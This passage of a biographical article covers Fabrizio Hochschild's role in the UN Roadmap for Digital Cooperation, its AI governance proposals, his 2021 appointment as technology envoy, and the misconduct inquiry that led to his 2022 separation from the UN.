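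Guterres gave an early indication of his plans in November 2019 at the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy. In *Digital Cooperation*, an article for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), a German political foundation, Hochschild writes that Guterres proposed there to strengthen the Forum, consider a global commitment on digital trust and security, and appoint a technology envoy.

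All three reappeared in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020), which Guterres presented on 11 June 2020. Digital Watch's *United Nations Secretary General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) dates the official document to 29 May. According to PassBlue, a digital cooperation unit attached to the UN75 office produced the roadmap. Hochschild's staff therefore contributed heavily to the text, but the commitments in it are the Secretary-General's.

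The Roadmap for Digital Cooperation begins with internet access. About 93% of people lived within reach of mobile broadband or internet services, but 3.6 billion were still offline because of cost, a lack of skills and missing cables. To get everyone online by 2030, Guterres proposed to define a minimum level of connectivity and an affordable price, and to bring investors together to consider a financing platform. He backed GIGA, a project to connect every school, and wanted better plans for connectivity in emergencies and rules that helped small internet providers. He also promoted digital public goods, meaning open software, data, AI models, standards and content that anyone may use, and supported a new alliance to spread them.

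He promised a coalition of governments, companies and civil groups to help people whom digital technology had left behind, and called for yearly scorecards. The gap between men's and women's internet use had reached 43% in the least developed countries. Resident Coordinators would draw up action plans with governments. He complained that much skills training followed what suppliers offered instead of what countries needed, and announced a network of providers and a facility run jointly by UNDP and the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU.

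OHCHR was to write guidance on checking new technologies for harm to human rights. Guterres asked governments to put those rights at the centre of their technology laws, and companies to take specific steps to protect privacy. He also wrote that the way social media platforms make money encourages them to collect personal data and would need to change. On security, he suggested a broad statement of shared principles for all member states to endorse, but promised only to keep exploring "whether and how" to pursue it. He favoured a high-level steering body, a narrower agenda and steadier funding for the Internet Governance Forum, but left open the larger choice among three models of global cooperation that the Panel had suggested. He announced that he would appoint an Envoy on Technology in 2021.

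eTrade for all's *Digital Roadmap*, an outside analysis, observes that Guterres pushed harder on inclusion and trod more carefully on cybersecurity. His wording supports this. He was most definite where UN agencies could act by themselves, and most tentative where rival governments would have to agree.

### The Roadmap on artificial intelligence

The Panel's AI recommendation had drawn hundreds of responses, but Guterres found a gap in "international coordination, collaboration and governance". He identified three problems. Developing countries were largely absent from the main forums on AI, or poorly represented there, though they stood to gain much from the technology. Existing efforts were uncoordinated, with over 160 sets of AI principles from organisations and governments and no common platform to bring them together. Public authorities needed more expertise to use AI well and oversee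 it. ITU's annual AI for Good summit was meant to help with this, but Guterres thought the world would keep missing opportunities without a broader and more systematic effort.

He also described how AI-made deepfakes had already been used to influence public opinion, and how facial recognition could misidentify members of minority groups or lead to arbitrary arrests. He wrote that such technologies must not erode human rights, deepen inequality or worsen discrimination.

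His main proposal was an advisory body on global AI cooperation, made up of governments, UN agencies, interested companies, universities and civil society groups. It would advise him and the wider world on AI that is trustworthy, safe, sustainable and based on human rights, and that promotes peace. It could also share good practice, publicise the work of UN agencies and host exchanges on technical standards and compliance, while respecting the mandates of existing institutions. A one-page summary, the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the body would build global capacity and help use AI to advance the UN's development goals.

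A body like this could have addressed the first two problems fairly directly by giving developing countries a seat and connecting scattered initiatives, but it would have had no power to make or enforce rules. The Panel's audits and certification schemes appear in a note to the Roadmap, but Guterres did not propose them himself. The closest measure he proposed was the exchanges on compliance.

He warned that autonomous weapons might make life-and-death decisions without human intervention. He endorsed the Panel's view that machines should not have that power, and linked it to his own earlier call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Member states were already discussing the matter under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Roadmap adds no new step towards a ban, and its list of planned actions on AI does not include weapons.

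### Hochschild's own views on AI

His public statements went further than the Roadmap in some respects. In the KAS article, written between the Berlin forum and the Roadmap, he argued that digital technologies had developed with little or no governance because people so often described regulation as a threat to innovation. He said companies had filled the gap with their own guidelines, which made them less accountable than rules from elected officials would. He thought business was coming to want quick and adaptable regulation. As an example of the dangers of biased AI, he cited skin cancer detection tools that work less well on dark skin. *International cooperation needed for secure, free digital world, says UN Special Advisor* (The Astana Times, 2020) reported that, on a visit to Kazakhstan in early 2020, he urged the region's countries to press for international as well as regional cooperation.

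After the Roadmap came out, two researchers questioned him more closely for KAS. Asked whether a global standard for AI would build trust, he replied that deciding what it would look like was "more complicated", since regulators, developers and users first had to agree on what "trustworthy" meant. He said that mechanisms for holding people accountable were mainly national, but that the UN could bring the parties together. It could also promote international accountability, as it had on disarmament and conflict diamonds, where member states supported it, which was a large condition. On harder questions, such as who in a supply chain should answer for an AI system whose functions keep changing, he suggested little beyond sharing good practice.

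His fullest statement was a speech to a forum at Tsinghua University, published on a page dated 19 December 2020. Hochschild (2020), in *Opening Remarks by Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild*, credited AI with helping to track COVID-19 and develop vaccines, but said e-commerce systems had failed to predict people's behaviour in the pandemic, which disrupted supply and demand around the world. He also said people could use AI for mass surveillance, for manipulating voters, or for crimes by autonomous weapons with "no easily traceable perpetrator". In his account, these risks were harder to manage because of rivalry between the great powers and because poorer countries relied on tools from abroad and often could not see how others used their data.

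Hochschild presented the advisory body and the weapons ban as Guterres's proposals. He then said he believed AI researchers and practitioners should consider a kind of Hippocratic oath, to put humans first and do no harm. He credited the idea to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and said the High-level Panel had supported it. He also wanted the world to reward good uses of AI and stigmatise bad ones, as it does with some nuclear and biochemical research.

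An oath might shape how members of a profession behave, but doctors also answer to licensing bodies, and treaties reinforce the stigma against nuclear and chemical weapons. Hochschild listed regulation and taxation among the possible forms of AI governance but did not say who would enforce the oath for researchers.

### What became of the AI proposal

The UN formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023, more than three years after the Roadmap and 21 months after Hochschild's UN employment ended. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), traces the body's origin to the Roadmap. Guterres had planned for governments, companies and other organisations to be members, but the members were individuals serving in a personal capacity.

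They found much the same gaps. Seven rich countries belonged to each of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries belonged to none. Their first recommendation was an independent scientific panel that would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks and on what remains uncertain. They also proposed a regular policy dialogue among governments, a fund and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

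In September 2024, the month the final report came out, world leaders addressed AI in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to their Pact for the Future. *5 questions for Robert Opp*, an interview from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), describes the compact as a set of concrete actions for using digital technologies and closing digital divides. The 40-member scientific panel on AI followed and first met in March 2026. Hochschild's involvement ended with the 2020 proposal and the early consultations on it, and others decided what the later bodies would be.

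The ban on autonomous weapons made less progress. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution that affirms that international law applies to such weapons and recalls similar resolutions from the two previous years. By then, governments had been discussing these weapons for more than a decade, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

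## The technology envoy post, the misconduct inquiry and later work, 2021 to 2026

### The envoy's mandate

On 22 January 2021 Guterres named Hochschild the first Envoy on Technology, at the rank of Under-Secretary-General. He was to lead the Roadmap's implementation, in close consultation with governments, technology companies and civil society, and to complement UN bodies' existing work. In its announcement, the United Nations cited his "diversified senior leadership experience" in the field and at headquarters, and mentioned technology only as a subject on which he had continued to assist Guterres while organising the anniversary.

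His successor, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the job more concretely in a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023). He called the envoy the UN's "focal point" on technology, the one senior official whom companies and civil society groups could go to if they found the UN bewildering. The envoy would also try to make the agencies' digital work coherent. ITU still led on connectivity and UNDP on development, and Gill agreed that he worked with such teams but was not in charge of them. His job also did not involve the UN's own computers.

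As in his earlier coordinating posts, Hochschild would have had no power to direct the agencies. This time his office also had to raise its own money.

### Donations and the July 2020 proposal

The envoy's office depended on donations because the UN's regular budget did not cover it. In an investigation published by May 2021, Politico described a July 2020 project proposal that the UN had sent to member states to raise funds, which put the office's total budget at $3,280,574. Ten governments, including Switzerland, China, the United Arab Emirates and Germany, and the Gates and Alibaba foundations had already paid for the UN's technology work. Politico reported that the envoy's own funding came only from member states, but PassBlue reported in October 2021 that it came mainly from European countries and foundations.

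The proposal also budgeted $421,404 a year for the envoy post, which Politico compared with an Under-Secretary-General's base salary of $200,998. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the base salary excludes the location adjustments that the UN adds, and neither figure shows what Hochschild earned.

His former staff told Politico that he had raised the money and lobbied governments for the new role himself. According to the proposal, UN75 funds paid the salaries of people setting up the envoy's office in the second half of 2020. A diplomat in Geneva found it "a little bit egregious" that he had helped to create a position for himself.

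That is somewhat unfair about the origins of the post, since Guterres had raised the possibility of an envoy before Hochschild had the anniversary job. But if Hochschild already hoped to be envoy while he was seeking the money, he had a conflict of interest. Neither outlet establishes when he became a candidate. He later rejected media reports of financial misconduct as false, without specifying which reports he meant.

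### Objections to his selection

Civil society groups had asked for an open process months earlier. In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now led an open letter calling for transparency, and its UN advocacy officer, Laura O'Brien, told Politico that they never heard back. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of such groups, wrote to Guterres the same month and, according to PassBlue, also asked for an envoy with the necessary technical expertise.

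Several governments had nominated candidates who were better known in technology policy. They included Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia; Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish member of the European Parliament; Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician working at Stanford University; and Gill, who had helped run the Panel's secretariat. Two former staff members and three diplomats told Politico that the UN interviewed none of them. A Western diplomat told PassBlue that the UN would normally have asked member states to submit qualified candidates, "particularly women".

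European governments had their own reasons to be annoyed. They had hoped for a strong advocate of regulation, wanted to lead the global debate on technology, and were among the donors.

On the day of his appointment, Hochschild described himself on Twitter as "a relative newcomer to the tech field". He said he was guided by the hopes and needs of the people he had worked alongside, such as survivors of war and poverty. Three days later, reporters asked the UN spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, about Hochschild's qualifications. Dujarric replied that Hochschild had dealt with the issue "for a bit of time" inside the UN and could bring different parties together, as Michelle Nichols reported for Reuters.

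He also had supporters in the field. Anriette Esterhuysen, who chaired the advisory group of the Internet Governance Forum, called him "an excellent choice" in a message to the group, *Secretary-General appoints Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile* (2021). She was also a senior adviser to the Association for Progressive Communications, which had pressed for expertise and transparency.

The objection about expertise is weaker than the one about process. Hochschild had worked on the UN's technology strategy for more than two years, and the envoy's main task was to get governments, companies and agencies to cooperate. So there was a good case for appointing him, but the other candidates apparently had no chance to argue for themselves.

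### The complaints

The UN placed Hochschild on paid leave on 27 January, five days after the appointment, while OIOS investigated complaints from women who had worked for him. The UN has not published the complaints, and the public knows of them only through news reports based on documents and anonymous sources.

Nichols reported accusations of bullying, aggressive outbursts, inappropriate remarks and messages at all hours. Politico interviewed five current and former UN staff members and described an inquiry into alleged discrimination, harassment, sexual harassment and abuse of authority. It acknowledged that investigators would have evidence it had not seen, and that this evidence might support the allegations or clear Hochschild. PassBlue reported that the allegations included racial as well as gender discrimination.

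Hochschild denied wrongdoing and told Politico that the allegations were "unfounded". On 28 January he told Nichols that he had heard of the complaints only the day before, did not know what they were based on and would cooperate fully with OIOS. He told PassBlue that he believed in due process, and that senior officials should meet the highest standards of integrity and create a proper working environment.

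The outlets disagree about how many women complained, when, and what UN officials knew before the appointment. The Associated Press published its figures a year later, when the UN announced his separation from the organization.

| Outlet | Complaints | Dates | Knowledge before 22 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PassBlue | Four known to it | Two in December 2020, two in January 2021 | Reports Guterres's denial that he knew |
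| Politico | Three | December 2020 and early January 2021 | A member of the Chef de Cabinet's office had received an email about a planned complaint |
| Nichols (Reuters) | Three | Within the two months before 28 January 2021 | Executive Office staff knew in December that one woman planned to complain |
| Associated Press | Three at first, "dozens" later | The first three in early January 2021 | Unnamed officials say that the first allegations were known weeks before Guterres says he learned of them |

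The counts of three and four complaints are easy to reconcile, since each outlet could count only those its sources knew about. The much larger claim of "dozens" rests on unnamed officials, and the UN has not confirmed any total.

### Who knew before the appointment

Politico saw an email dated 11 December 2020, six weeks before the appointment, in which a former member of Hochschild's staff asked an aide in the Chef de Cabinet's office for advice on making a formal complaint. She said that too many people working under him were asking her how to cope, and that she felt some guilt for not having done more the year before. The aide replied with a contact in the office that gives UN staff legal help.

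Guterres told a news conference on 28 January that he had learned of the allegations that Tuesday, two days earlier, according to The Independent's *UN puts new tech envoy on leave after sexual harassment allegations*. Dujarric had told PassBlue the same on the Tuesday. But Dujarric told Nichols that Guterres was informed on 27 January that OIOS had received complaints and would investigate. Dujarric may have been referring to two separate events, Guterres first hearing of the allegations and OIOS later formally notifying him.

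The timing of the OIOS inquiry is harder to reconcile with that statement. People with knowledge of the inquiry told Politico that investigators had interviewed the complainants in early and mid-January, before the appointment. OIOS works independently of the Secretary-General, so it could have begun without telling him. However, an aide in his own office had known since December that a complaint was likely. The reports do not show that this aide told Guterres, and they do not explain why a check on a candidate for such a senior post did not uncover the matter.

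Staff who spoke to Politico blamed a culture of favouritism at the top of the UN. One employee who had worked with Hochschild said his record in conflict zones made him an "archetypal 'hero'" and gave him a "free pass". There was stronger evidence of a broader harassment problem. In a 2019 UN study, one in three employees and contractors said they had experienced sexual harassment in the previous two years. Purna Sen, who had worked on the problem at UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, said in December 2020 that the presumption of innocence had in practice become distrust of people who complained. The UN told Politico that Guterres took the issue seriously and had set up a specialised team, mostly women, to investigate sexual harassment.

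### The inquiry and the expiring contract

While Hochschild was on leave, Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an Assistant Secretary-General in the UN's economic and social department, ran the envoy's office. In July 2021 some of his former UN75 staff wrote a letter of support that called him an exceptional manager who had helped many of them grow professionally. People the organisers had asked to sign told PassBlue that about a hundred current and former colleagues had signed, though other sources suggested that far fewer senior people had done so.

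OIOS reported its findings to the UN's human resources and management departments in August. PassBlue's sources said the investigation had confirmed evidence supporting some of the complaints, but did not say which ones. In September Hochschild declined to comment, saying the process required confidentiality from everyone involved. PassBlue reported that by November he had challenged the findings and was refusing to resign.

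The uncertainty also affected the office's finances. Its budget ran only to the end of 2021, and in October PassBlue reported that Guterres had discussed the vacancy with a European Union official. UN sources thought the talks might also concern long-term funding, and that the preferred candidate would bring money or persuade the General Assembly to pay. The Hill's *UN tech envoy out after investigation into workplace misconduct* cited a later Politico report in which an EU official said of Hochschild, "What is clear is he will not continue". The UN had announced no outcome at that point.

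A separate dispute over his contract produced the only public court document in his name, the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Hochschild v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2021). According to the Tribunal, the UN notified him on 26 November that it would not renew his appointment when it expired on 31 December. PassBlue places that decision in December, but the Tribunal's date is more reliable. On 8 December he requested an internal review, called a management evaluation, and asked the Tribunal to suspend the decision in the meantime. The next day the UN suspended the decision and extended his appointment to 31 January 2022.

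Judge Joelle Adda rejected the application on 14 December because the extension had given Hochschild the temporary relief he wanted, which left her nothing to decide. She did not consider whether the UN was entitled to let the contract lapse, and she did not discuss the misconduct case.

### The separation and his reply

On 26 January 2022, Dujarric announced that Hochschild's leave had ended and that he had been "separated from the service of the organization". Dujarric gave no reasons, saying the accountability process was confidential, and the UN published no findings.

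The UN had confirmed the separation and the investigation, but not which allegations, if any, it had upheld. News reports were more specific. The Associated Press reported that Guterres had dismissed him after an investigation into allegations of sexual harassment, but that the case had reportedly focused more on bullying and the treatment of subordinates. NDTV's *Let's Part Ways* (2022), a syndicated agency report, attributed the dismissal in its headline to allegations of sexual misconduct.

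Hochschild replied on Twitter, thanking the colleagues who had stood up for him against "false and defamatory media reports", including reports of sexual harassment and financial misconduct, which he said "did not hold up in the investigation". He wrote that his eagerness to deliver had led some people to see him as "an overbearing and over-demanding supervisor", and he apologised for that. He also said that several factors had undermined his "most basic due process rights", and that he was considering an independent review by the UN Dispute Tribunal.

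He apologized for how some staff saw him but did not admit to misconduct. The most specific public account of the result comes from Hochschild, the person under investigation, who said that the two most serious kinds of allegation had failed. PassBlue's sources do not contradict him, since the evidence for "some" complaints could have concerned only his management. Outsiders cannot check either account without the findings.

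That evening, 33 current and former colleagues released a letter expressing "great concern and dismay". The signatories included Andrew Gilmour, a former Assistant Secretary-General for human rights; Michael Moeller, a former head of the UN office in Geneva; and Ahmad Fawzi, a former UN media chief there. They called Hochschild "an exceptional colleague" and blamed a media campaign for his removal. They considered the sanction unprecedentedly harsh and "disproportionate to the facts and conduct concerned".

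His separation appears to have been a disciplinary measure, though the UN did not call it one. His extended contract had only five days left, so the UN could have let it expire, and his supporters' letter described a "sanction" for conduct related to "the management of human resources in his office". The signatories disputed the UN's account of the conduct and said that some of them had been witnesses. Those witnesses may have known the facts at first hand, but they had also chosen to defend him, and the women who complained had no comparable public statement in which to respond.

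No public ruling on his separation could be identified.

### His successor

The UN had already opened recruitment for the envoy post when it announced the separation. Guterres appointed Gill in June 2022. Gill had a first degree in electronics and communications, had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and had chaired the UN's group of government experts on autonomous weapons. His appointment met campaigners' 2020 demand for an envoy with technical knowledge. He was also one of the candidates the UN had reportedly not interviewed when it first filled the post.

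Gill told the Carnegie Council that the work had begun as the Secretary-General's own initiative but was becoming a process that member states would decide. He said the General Assembly passed a resolution in October 2022 calling for a Summit of the Future in 2024, where member states would negotiate the Global Digital Compact. He accepted that reaching consensus this way was slow, but considered it necessary to give every country a say.

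### Work since leaving the UN

Little public information is available about what Hochschild has done since. IFIT lists him as a non-resident senior fellow. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation, lists him as a special adviser at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains officials and hosts discussions on security. Both profiles are undated, so it is unclear when he took up these roles or whether he still holds them. The profiles share most of their text, and both credit him with leading the UN's digital cooperation work but omit his appointment as envoy.

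No writing or talks by Hochschild on AI since he left the UN are readily available. In August 2025 IFIT launched an initiative on AI and conflict resolution. This followed a study in which its researchers tested six language models by asking them for advice about conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. IFIT does not name Hochschild in its description of either project.
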